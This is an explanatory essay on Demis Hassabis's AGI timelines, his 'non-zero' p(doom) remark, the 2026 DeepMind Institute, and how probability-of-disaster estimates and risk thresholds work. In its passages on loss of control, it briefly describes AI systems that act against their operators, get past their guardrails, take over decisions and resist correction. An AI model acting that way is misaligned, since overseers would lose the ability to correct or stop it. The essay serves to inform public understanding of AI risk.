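# Demis Hassabis on the non-zero probability of an AGI disaster, and the DeepMind Institute

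## Hassabis, AGI and the events of 2026

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist and neuroscientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026. The company was part of Google for most of that time. He is now chair of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, in two to three years, and says the probability that it ends in disaster is "non-zero". In July 2026 he published a plan for testing the most capable models before release. In September he and two colleagues opened the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI.

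### Career

Hassabis began in computer games. In a conversation for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Manyika and Hassabis go back over those years: he programmed AI for games, studied computer science at Cambridge and thought of himself as an engineer, until an old interest in the brain took him into cognitive neuroscience. (The interviewer, James Manyika, is a senior Google executive and one of the institute's directors.)

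General intelligence was DeepMind's aim from the start. When the company merged with Google's other main AI team, Google Brain, in 2023, Google DeepMind published Hassabis's note to staff as *Announcing Google DeepMind*. In it he recalled that in 2010 many people thought general AI was science fiction, decades away. He has long summed up the plan as solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. He therefore warns about AGI as someone who has spent his working life trying to build it and still wants to.

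Hassabis received the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2021 DeepMind spun off Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis also heads, to discover drugs using that work.

### The change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced a reorganisation of Google DeepMind. Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive and became chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and also oversees the development of Gemini. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president who reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and nobody now holds a separate post of chief executive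 at the laboratory.

Hassabis gave AGI as his reason for stepping back from daily operations. In *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), the news agency ANI reported that he said AGI was "close at hand" and that the change would let him concentrate on its broader development. He told staff that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity, and that he would also spend more time at Isomorphic. *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026), a wire report carried by eNCA, described his new role as more focused on "long-term strategy".

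Nolan also reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, was months behind its original June target, and that Google had lost several leading researchers. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee of 27 years, announced his departure the same day, and Alphabet's shares fell about 5%. None of this shows that the stated reason was false. Nolan describes the change as formalising a move away from daily management that Hassabis had already begun, and the institute opened exactly six weeks later, which fits what he told staff. But Google may also have wanted a new person in charge of building a late product, and the public record doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

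Press reports are a poor guide to Hassabis's title. Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* (2026), published on 15 July, calls him co-founder and chief executive, which was correct at the time. Some reports from late October still call him chief executive, eleven weeks after that had stopped being true. The change affects how to read his statements. In July, he proposed outside tests for new models whose development he directed. By the time he argued in September about how fast the industry should move, Kavukcuoglu was running the laboratory from day to day. Hassabis presumably still had a great deal of influence, but he no longer had the same direct control over the schedule.

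### What the terms mean

In the institute's launch essay, Shane Legg, Hassabis and Manyika define AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports this definition and notes that the directors admit present systems still fail at some basic tasks. "We expect those gaps to be closed soon," they write. Because the definition requires every capability, a model that proves hard theorems but miscounts the objects in a photograph would not meet it, however useful it was. Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and its Chief AGI Scientist, told the *Financial Times* at the launch that it was too early to declare that anyone had reached AGI.

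*Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026), on the French site Developpez.com, reports that the directors concede the technology still lacks consistency and creativity. According to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), Hassabis stressed the word "general" in an October interview with Ben Cohen of *The Wall Street Journal* and said that AGI, unlike current models, would be able to think consistently and come up with original ideas.

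He has also proposed a test for the second of these abilities, which he calls the Einstein Test. Kanchwala explains in *'It's Soon'* that developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and then see whether it could derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Hardly any human could pass. That is consistent with the definition if "the human brain" means what the best human brains have managed, but the test would be far too strict if AGI meant an AI as able as an ordinary person. It would also be hard to run, because developers would have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training data and would have much less text to train on than they use today.

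The definition describes what a system can do. It doesn't address danger, or what the system or its owners will do with those abilities. People who worry about AGI usually have in mind one of two ways it could cause harm.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A criminal gang might use a model to break into a hospital's network, or a terrorist might use one to help make a pathogen. In such cases the system does what its user wants.

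Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. It can happen without anyone intending harm, and it requires different remedies from misuse. Vetting customers and blocking dangerous requests may keep a model away from a terrorist, but those measures do little if the model itself is pursuing something its developers never wanted. The directors' launch essay names cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns and links loss of control to "future self-improving systems", meaning AI that does the work of building better AI.

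A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model can qualify when it is released and no longer qualify a year later, even if it hasn't changed, so a rule written for frontier models applies to different systems each year. Google's candidates are its leading Gemini models.

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The "p" stands for probability, and researchers and executives often give theirs as a percentage. The number expresses a personal degree of belief, and no one can calculate it from past cases the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire. People also differ over what counts as doom and whether they mean this decade or the whole future, so two people who both say "10%" may be making very different predictions.

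### How his forecast has moved

Hassabis has brought his date for AGI forward several times. At a briefing in London in March 2025, he put human-level AI five to ten years away. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), gives the most detailed record of the later changes. According to the article, he said in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years, with computing power as the main bottleneck. Reports from May put his estimate at about 2030, possibly 2029. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, with a margin of error of no more than one year. By October, in the *Wall Street Journal* interview, he gave a range of two to three years and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

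Forecasts in the form "so many years from now" are hard to compare, because the starting point moves. Converted to calendar dates they look like this:

| When he spoke | What he said | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | about 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |
| June 2026 | three to five years, give or take one | mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
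| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

In the four months between June and October, the early end of his range moved about eight months earlier and the late end about twenty months earlier. He therefore dropped most of the slower scenarios rather than just counting down to the same dates. But in June he allowed a margin of a year, which widens that forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2032, and the whole October range fits inside it. He has moved toward the early edge of what he already thought possible, a smaller change than "from five years to two" would suggest.

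The reports agree on the direction of Hassabis's estimates, but the exact path is less certain than a table makes it look. Kanchwala notes that news outlets give different earlier figures, including longer ranges from Davos and from the India AI Impact Summit in February, and calls the trajectory disputed. The April statement also differs from the rest because it gives a deadline and a rough confidence ("very likely"), while the others give a range without indicating how likely AGI is to arrive outside it.

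They contain little about his reasons. 澎湃新闻 cites progress at Isomorphic Labs as one reason for the October forecast. The company raised $2.1 billion in May, plans to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026, and reported in February that its drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of proteins binding to drug-like molecules. But the article doesn't quote Hassabis making this connection, and it is weak because a large investment and a better tool for one branch of chemistry are evidence that specialised AI is improving, which bears only indirectly on whether a single system will soon have every ability of the human mind.

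He isn't alone in expecting AGI soon. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors in AI, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, meaning by January 2028 at the latest. As Kanchwala notes, the two men use different definitions, and agreeing on a number doesn't make it right. Both also lead or have led companies that raise money and recruit staff on the strength of such expectations. That is a reason to discount their forecasts somewhat, but not to dismiss them, since they also see unreleased models before anyone else does.

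The forecast matters to his views on risk mainly because it implies how much time is left to prepare. At Stanford he described AGI as ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, a century of change in a decade. If he is right that it will arrive in late 2028 or 2029, governments and companies have two or three years to set up whatever safeguards they want in place first. A slower approach would be much less risky if AGI arrives in 2035.

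### Dates

The institute was launched in September 2026, although some accounts place the coverage in October. Constantin reported the launch on 16 September, as did Curi (2026) in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, which drew on an announcement shared with Axios. The confusion may come from another round of articles about Hassabis in October, after his speech in Dublin and the *Wall Street Journal* interview. His July essay could also be misdated, because the DeepMind Institute's website lists it among the launch publications, though a note there explains that it first appeared on X. He wrote it two months before the institute opened, while he was still chief executive.

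- **14 July 2026:** Hassabis publishes *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age*, in which he proposes a US-led standards body to test frontier models.
- **5 August 2026:** He gives up the post of chief executive and becomes chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei says that the AI industry must slow down.
- **16 September 2026:** Legg, Hassabis and Manyika launch the DeepMind Institute.
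- **14 October 2026:** Hassabis speaks at the International AI Summit in Dublin and warns of a serious security incident within about two years unless safety standards rise.

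## Where the "non-zero" remark comes from

On 18 September 2026, two days after the institute opened, Developpez.com, a French site for software developers, published *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*. The full headline ends with the quotation "Probabilité non nulle de désastre" (non-zero probability of disaster), which it attributes to Hassabis. He probably didn't say this at the launch, though most readers would assume he did. He had called the risk of doom from AI "non-zero" on a podcast fourteen months earlier, and no known statement from the week of the launch contains the phrase.

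### The September headline

The remark doesn't seem to come from the launch essay. Constantin quotes the essay at some length, including the directors' claim that this is "a critical moment to ensure we build AGI safely" and the dangers they name, but the quoted passages give no probability. Legg, Hassabis and Manyika wrote the essay together, and the French site's own summary credits its claims about AGI to "les directeurs" (the directors). The headline credits the probability to Hassabis alone, which suggests that he wrote or said it by himself.

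He wrote the July essay by himself, and the institute republished it at the launch, so a reporter looking through the new website would have come across it. But several outlets had already covered the essay in July, and none of them put a probability in the headline. Developpez.com ran *Demis Hassabis, PDG de Google DeepMind, met en garde contre l'arrivée imminente*, about the approach of AGI and the plan for an American standards body. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) led with the proposal to screen models and, if dangers mount, to coordinate a slowdown. TechRadar was looking for the most anxious lines, and in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* it chose that phrase and "precious window before AGI arrives". An admission of non-zero risk would have suited that article well. Its absence counts slightly against the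 July essay as the source, but only slightly, because the proposal was bigger news than the non-zero remark would have been.

Hassabis could also have made the remark to a journalist in launch week, but Constantin draws on an interview that Legg gave to the *Financial Times*. Curi, who received the announcement from the institute, presented the launch as an effort to make complex academic research accessible to the public. Neither headline mentions the odds of disaster.

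The best explanation is that the French site reused an older interview. French has no settled equivalent for "p(doom)", and "probabilité de désastre" is a natural translation, so a writer reporting that Hassabis's p(doom) is non-zero could easily have arrived at the headline's wording. This is a conjecture, and finding the remark in a sentence of either essay that the press overlooked would refute it. If it is right, the headline is not evidence that Hassabis became more worried in September 2026, or that he helped found the institute because he had revised his view of the danger.

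### What he told Lex Fridman in July 2025

The clearest original source for the remark is an interview with Lex Fridman, an American computer scientist who hosts a long-form podcast. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Fridman asked Hassabis almost two hours into the conversation for his p(doom), which Fridman explained as the probability that human civilization destroys itself. Fridman called his own question ridiculous.

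Hassabis answered that he had no number, because a number would imply "a level of precision that is not there". He didn't know how other people arrived at theirs, and he found the notion slightly ridiculous. He would only say that "it's definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible", which he called "pretty sobering". He was sure that there is some risk, but less sure that it is big enough to be worth spending money and effort on.

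He then explained what makes the risk so hard to estimate. Nobody knows what these technologies will be able to do, how fast they will improve once they take off, or how controllable they will be. Some of the problems may turn out to be much easier than researchers thought, and others may be harder than anyone now guesses. So his objection is to the false precision of a figure, and he doesn't dispute that the danger exists. (Whether that objection justifies giving no figure at all is a separate question.)

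In the same answer, Hassabis set the possible benefits of curing all diseases, solving the energy problem, ending scarcity and travelling to the stars against "these P-Doom scenarios". He concluded that with so much uncertainty and such large stakes both ways, the only rational course was "to proceed with cautious optimism".

That conclusion needs more than the two premises he stated. Someone just as unsure about AI, who agreed that the stakes were enormous, could argue for stopping until researchers know more. Hassabis leans toward going ahead because of a further belief, which he added a moment later. Given climate change, ageing and limited resources, he said, he would be "really worried for humanity" if something like AI were not on the way. He is comparing a world that builds AGI with a world that has serious problems and no new means of solving them. A critic can accept that comparison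 and still object to the pace. Climate change and ageing do enormous harm, but few people expect either to end civilization within a decade, and AI that arrived ten years later could still help with both. People would die during the delay of diseases that AI might have cured, but that is a different kind of harm from losing everything.

His remedy in 2025 was for scientists to use the scientific method to define the risks more precisely and then address them. He thought this "probably" needed ten times the effort it was getting as AGI came closer. He didn't say whether he meant money, people or computing power, and he gave no starting figure, so it would be difficult to tell whether the world had met his target.

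### The Axios summit in December 2025

Hassabis reportedly also made the remark on 4 December 2025, when Axios co-founder Mike Allen interviewed him on stage at the outlet's AI+ summit in San Francisco. The evidence for this is weaker. Axios' own report, *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), leaves the remark out. An online summary, TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, lists "P(doom) is non-zero" among its eight main points and adds that he refused to put a figure on it but commits significant resources to safety. The wording is the summary writer's, and the summary doesn't include Allen's question.

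Other coverage of the interview quotes Hassabis as saying "It's non-zero" about the narrower possibility that an advanced system might "jump the guardrail", or get past the limits its developers set. This would be a much milder claim than the one he made to Fridman, because a system can get past a safeguard and do little or no damage before somebody notices. The two versions may come from the same answer, in which he moved from one idea to the other, but it isn't safe to assume that he was simply repeating in December what he had said in July. He doesn't give a number or say "non-negligible" in either version.

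Axios reported Hassabis's comments on nearer dangers. He said the road to AGI could bring "catastrophic outcomes", such as an attack on energy or water infrastructure. He thought this was "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps without very sophisticated AI, and called it the most obvious weak point. He said this was one reason Google concentrates so heavily on cybersecurity. He also described the best case, which he had worked toward all his life, as "a kind of radical abundance" in which humanity has solved its biggest problems.

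At that point, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away and guessed that it would take one or two more breakthroughs as important as the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. His forecast hadn't changed since March, so it shortened almost entirely in 2026, after both interviews in which he is on record calling the risk non-zero.

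### Which disasters he has in mind

Fridman then asked whether Hassabis worried more about people abusing the technology or about AGI itself. Hassabis replied that the two dangers "operate over different timescales" and that it was equally important to address both.

He described misuse as individuals or rogue states using a general-purpose technology for harmful ends. He thinks this is hard to prevent because the obvious defence, restricting access, conflicts with his strong support for open science and open-source software. DeepMind gave AlphaFold to the scientific community on that principle. But terrorists can also get anything that scientists can download and build on, and he told Fridman that he had not heard a clear solution. The problem is worse for a general model than for AlphaFold, because a model that can help a chemist plan an experiment may also help someone plan an attack.

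He expects the danger of losing control to grow as systems become more "agentic", meaning that they carry out long tasks on their own instead of answering one question at a time. Developers then have to make sure that the guardrails hold and that the systems do what people want. He linked this problem to the approach of AGI, but described misuse as something bad actors ordinarily do with any new technology. This explains why he put misuse first in his remark about timescales.

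He also pointed out that the dangers are linked. AI might give early warning of biological or nuclear misuse, but only if the monitoring AI is itself reliable, so a developer that can't control its systems also loses a defence against terrorists. Hassabis thought this might require some international agreement on basic standards, at least between the United States and China.

Hassabis seems to have had the same two risks in mind in another interview of that period, with Steven Levy of *WIRED*. Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society* reports that two risks keep him up at night, but that he didn't think "today's AI systems" warranted a pause in development. These views were consistent in 2025 because he associated loss of control, the risk that would most justify a pause, with systems that didn't exist yet.

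In his account, competition makes both kinds of harm more likely. When Fridman asked whether states might start a new Manhattan Project to turn AI into a weapon, Hassabis said this would be very dangerous. He hoped for something closer to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, where leading scientists from many countries would complete the last steps to AGI together and carefully. A year later, in June 2026, he spoke at Stanford's business school, which quotes him on a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). A laboratory that fears losing such a race has a reason to cut its tests short, and a poorly tested model is easier to abuse and harder to control.

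Whether or not he means extinction here, Hassabis has treated it as a serious possibility. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, which began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did Legg and Manyika, who now direct the institute with him. The statement gave no probability, but signing it meant agreeing that the risk was large enough to deserve a major effort, which is close to what Hassabis meant two years later by "non-negligible".

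Hassabis had expressed unease before the statement. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo recalls interviewing him for *TIME* in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Hassabis advised against "moving fast and breaking things" and compared some people in his field to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material".

Hassabis didn't define disaster in the 2025 interviews. He accepted Fridman's version, the self-destruction of human civilization, which is broader than extinction because people could survive the collapse of their civilization. It would also include a nuclear war that had nothing to do with AI, though his answer was plainly about AI. At the Axios summit, his "catastrophic outcomes" included attacks on power and water supplies, which could kill many people without destroying civilization.

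Hassabis's own words help show which of these "non-zero" refers to. He thought attacks on infrastructure were almost happening already, so it would be very odd for him to describe their probability as non-zero. The phrase makes sense only for a much less likely and much worse outcome. In the Fridman interview, then, "non-zero" refers to the end of civilization, with extinction as the extreme case. The French "désastre" is less specific, and someone who reads only the headline could take it to mean anything from a regional blackout to the death of everyone on Earth.

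### How his wording changed in 2026

Hassabis's reported remarks from 2026 are mostly about time. In May, at Google's annual developer conference, he said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", by which he means the early stage of a transformation driven by AI. He used the image again at Stanford in June and in his July essay. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he thought society had only a few years left to prepare. On a World Economic Forum podcast from Davos, he said that after AGI arrives "we would be in uncharted territory". In Dublin in October, he warned that AI agents could cause serious incidents within one or two years, according to ABC Color's *Agentes de IA podrían causar "incidentes graves" en uno o dos años* (2026).

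None of these reports quotes him repeating "non-zero" or "non-negligible". He may still have used the words, since journalists choose what to quote, and Axios left the remark out of its own account of the December interview. His emphasis had clearly changed, though. In July 2025 he mainly talked about how little anyone knew about the risk, and by 2026 he was telling people that they had little time to deal with it.

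His remedies also became more concrete. In 2025 he wanted more research and hoped for some international agreement on standards. By July 2026 he had his plan for a standards body. In the October interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, 澎湃新闻 reports, he said that it isn't enough to discuss the risks of AI without offering workable solutions, and that he spends a lot of time thinking about them.

The largest substantive change concerns loss of control. In the Fridman interview, Hassabis treated it as a problem that would grow as systems approached AGI, and as late as September 2026 the directors' launch essay still placed it in the future. In Dublin a month later, he spoke of it as having begun. Jornal de Brasília's *IA pode provocar 'incidentes graves' em um ou dois anos* (2026) quotes him as saying that recent cases in which people lost control of autonomous agents "are, in a way, warning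 signs". Briefly losing control of an agent is far less serious than the end of civilization, so this doesn't contradict the launch essay, but it does mean that he no longer regards the problem as purely hypothetical.

His description of the benefits has hardly changed. At Stanford he repeated the comparison with the Industrial Revolution that he had made in the Fridman interview. In the October interview he spoke of sitting down with an AGI system and some great human scientists to work out the next level of physics. He also expected the public to feel the benefits first in their health. He said the obstacles he could see were difficult but not impossible to overcome.

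Hassabis hasn't said whether his estimate of the probability changed when his forecast did. His argument in 2025 gives some reason to think it should have risen. That year he said that, as AGI came closer, safety research needed about ten times as much effort, and he now expects AGI several years sooner than he did then. Unless that effort has grown very quickly, less safety work will be done before AGI arrives than he could have hoped for in 2025. But he also said that some of the problems might turn out to be easier than expected, and a year of working with more capable models could have persuaded him that they are. He could keep calling the probability "non-zero" even if his estimate had risen or fallen a great deal.

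## What a non-zero probability says and leaves out

Probabilities of one in a billion and one in two are both non-zero, so when Hassabis calls the risk of an AI disaster non-zero, he rules out only the view that it can't happen. People with very different estimates can all use the word accurately. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) opened with researchers' admission of "a non-zero chance" that AI would kill off humanity within a decade. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, had put that chance at more than 10%, but "non-zero" would also describe an estimate of one in a million.

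Hassabis added that the risk is probably "non-negligible", which is a stronger claim than "non-zero". Whether a risk is negligible depends on what it would cost to reduce. With a few assumptions, anyone can work out the threshold, but they first need to know which outcome the probability refers to.

### What an estimate has to specify

A usable estimate specifies the event, the period, the condition under which it holds and the precautions it takes for granted.

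The probability can change greatly depending on which event is being forecast. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI experts, asked about two kinds of harm. In its paper *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% probability that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. "Doom" could refer to the second event or to something worse.

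The time period matters almost as much. Assuming rapid progress, the same experts gave the larger catastrophe a 1% probability by 2030 and 10% by 2100. Two people who say "1%" and "10%" may therefore agree completely if they are referring to different periods.

Some estimates of the risk assume that AGI arrives, while others include the possibility that it never does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Using that figure, a 10% risk if AGI arrives is an 8% risk overall, assuming there is no risk without AGI. Hassabis expects AGI within three years, so for him the two estimates would be nearly the same.

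The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the condition down further. They write p1 for the probability that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives, and p2 for the probability that it then takes over the main decisions. The AI's goals may conflict with human welfare from the start (p3), or they may start out well, go wrong later and resist correction (p4). Disaster can come by either route, so:

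p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

If all four probabilities are one half, the total is about 19%. If arrival is certain, takeover and bad initial goals each have a probability of 30%, and resistance to correction has a probability of 50%, the total is about 20%. Growiec and Prettner offer these figures as illustrations and caution against attributing them to any particular expert. But people with very different beliefs can reach nearly the same total. Someone with the first set of beliefs thinks the technology may never arrive, while someone with the second is sure it will but thinks people will probably stay in charge of it.

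Estimates also depend on what people do about the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about two scenarios. In one, companies and governments add no new precautions against AI risks, and in the other they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. On average, the experts put the probability that AI with dangerous capabilities causes a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% in the first scenario and 12% in the second. For AI with the wrong goals, the average fell from about 17% to 9%.

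Pichai, Google's chief executive, uses this dependence to argue for optimism. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports his view that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. If he is right, the estimated probability of disaster might be low even for a very dangerous technology, because frightened people would handle it well. But if the low estimate led people to relax, it would no longer be accurate.

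Hassabis accepted Fridman's definition of the event but gave no period, condition or level of precaution.

### When a risk stops being negligible

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would destroy something worth L. The expected loss is p·L. A precaution that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk lowers the expected loss by p·r·L, and it is worth taking when this saving exceeds the cost, that is, when p·r·L > C. Dividing both sides by r·L gives the threshold:

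p* = C / (r·L)

For that precaution, the risk is non-negligible if p is above the threshold. Otherwise, the money would do more good elsewhere.

Take a safety programme that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk, and value the loss at $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. Then r·L is $10 trillion, and $10 billion divided by $10 trillion is 0.1%. Anyone who thinks the probability of disaster is higher than one in a thousand should want the programme. The threshold moves a long way as the assumptions change:

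| Case | Cost (C) | Share of risk removed (r) | Loss (L) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $10 billion | 10% | $100 trillion | 0.1% |
| Less effective programme | $10 billion | 1% | $100 trillion | 1% |
| More effective programme | $10 billion | 50% | $100 trillion | 0.02% |
| Much more expensive programme | $1 trillion | 10% | $100 trillion | 10% |
| Larger loss | $10 billion | 10% | $8,000 trillion | 0.00125% |

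So there is no single point at which a risk becomes non-negligible. The same 2% risk easily justifies the $10 billion programme but falls far short of justifying the $1 trillion one.

The figure for r is probably the hardest to defend, since nobody has measured how much of the danger a given programme would remove. It could even be negative. If strict rules in one country let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead, the rules would add to the risk and would not be worth having at any value of p.

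A loss of $100 trillion is also far too low for the end of civilization, because it covers only one year's output and leaves out the value of people's lives. The last row of the table uses a value of $1 million for each of eight billion lives, much less than American regulators use when they weigh safety rules. This lowers the threshold to one in 80,000.

The threshold falls further if L includes future generations. Extinction would prevent all future people from being born, and valuing their lives as highly as present ones could make L a thousand or a million times larger. As L grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, and every non-zero risk becomes non-negligible. Knowing that a risk is non-zero would be enough to settle a decision only in this extreme case. But the same reasoning would require almost unlimited spending against any conceivable route to extinction. It could also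 justify developing AI faster, since AI might prevent some other catastrophe. Hassabis has a similar reason for worrying about a world without AI.

The threshold is higher if a precaution delays AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026 in which the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. If a one-year delay led to that many more deaths, about 1.1 million, valuing each life at $1 million would add $1.1 trillion to the precaution's $10 billion cost. With the larger loss, the threshold would then rise from 0.00125% to about 0.14%.

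That calculation is crude. The forecasters compared two long-run scenarios and weren't asked about a one-year pause. The three diseases are also only part of the harm from delay, because the same experts expected Americans to live ten years longer in 2100 with rapid progress than with slow. If a year's delay caused ten million deaths, the threshold would be about 1.25%. That would still be well below many published estimates of the risk, but people who dismiss the harm from delay leave out what may be the largest term in the calculation.

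Whether to build the technology at all is a separate decision. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for economic growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. Their baseline answer is 0.28%. (A sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table has 0.0028 as a fraction.) The result depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The planner would accept a 45% risk if it loses value somewhat more slowly, so that utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, but only about one in 87,000 if it loses value faster. In the cautious cases, there is a limit to how good wealth can make life, so no amount of wealth can make up for a substantial chance of extinction.

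Caring more about the future doesn't always make the planner more careful, because future people would also enjoy the growth. When Growiec and Prettner cut the annual discount on future welfare from 3% to 0.2%, the tolerable risk falls from 0.28% to 0.08% in the baseline case but rises from 45% to 88% in the logarithmic case. They count only consumption as a benefit. A planner who also valued longer lives, as Hassabis does when he talks about curing all diseases, would presumably accept more risk.

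### What others have estimated

Published estimates range from almost zero to almost one, partly because they answer different questions.

| Source | Who answered, and when | Event and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment; no deadline | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues | 661 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | the same outcome, through human inability to control AI | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
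| Grace and colleagues | 655 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | AI causes the same outcome within 100 years | median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | panel of 272 experts, late 2025 | over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or comparable harm by 2030, from AI with dangerous capabilities | mean 21.5%, or 12% with pragmatic precautions |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
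| Axios | Dario Amodei, September 2025 | things go "really, really badly"; no deadline | 25% |
| Axios | Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | human extinction within ten years | over 10% |
| Growiec and Prettner | Yann LeCun, undated | "doom" | under 0.01% |

The first three rows come from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. About 15% of the people they contacted took part. The respondents answered in the year GPT-4 came out, so the survey is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still useful as evidence about the method. Extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the researchers who got the narrower question gave a median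 twice as high. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affects the result. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

The estimate also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put an adapted version of the first question to people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer was around 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median. People who choose to attend such an event are probably already more worried about AI risk than average.

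The experts who considered dangerous capabilities gave the highest group figure in the table, but for a far smaller disaster. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, notes that most risk-governance frameworks would treat even a 10% chance of such a catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The threshold formula shows why the experts' figure should not be applied to the end of civilization. For a loss of exactly $100 billion, the $10 billion programme that removes a tenth of the risk would break even only if the disaster were certain.

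The 2026 panel's estimate is probably the most useful of these for judging Hassabis, because it separates slow progress from rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The physical tasks go beyond what Hassabis means by AGI, but this is much closer to his forecast than the slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant. For someone who shares his dates, the relevant figures are therefore the 10%, and the 1% the same experts gave for 2030.

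Amodei's 25% is much looser. According to Windows Central, Jim VandeHei of Axios asked him on stage for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term p(doom) and gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a future that is merely all right, so he was probably conveying how worried he was more than giving a forecast.

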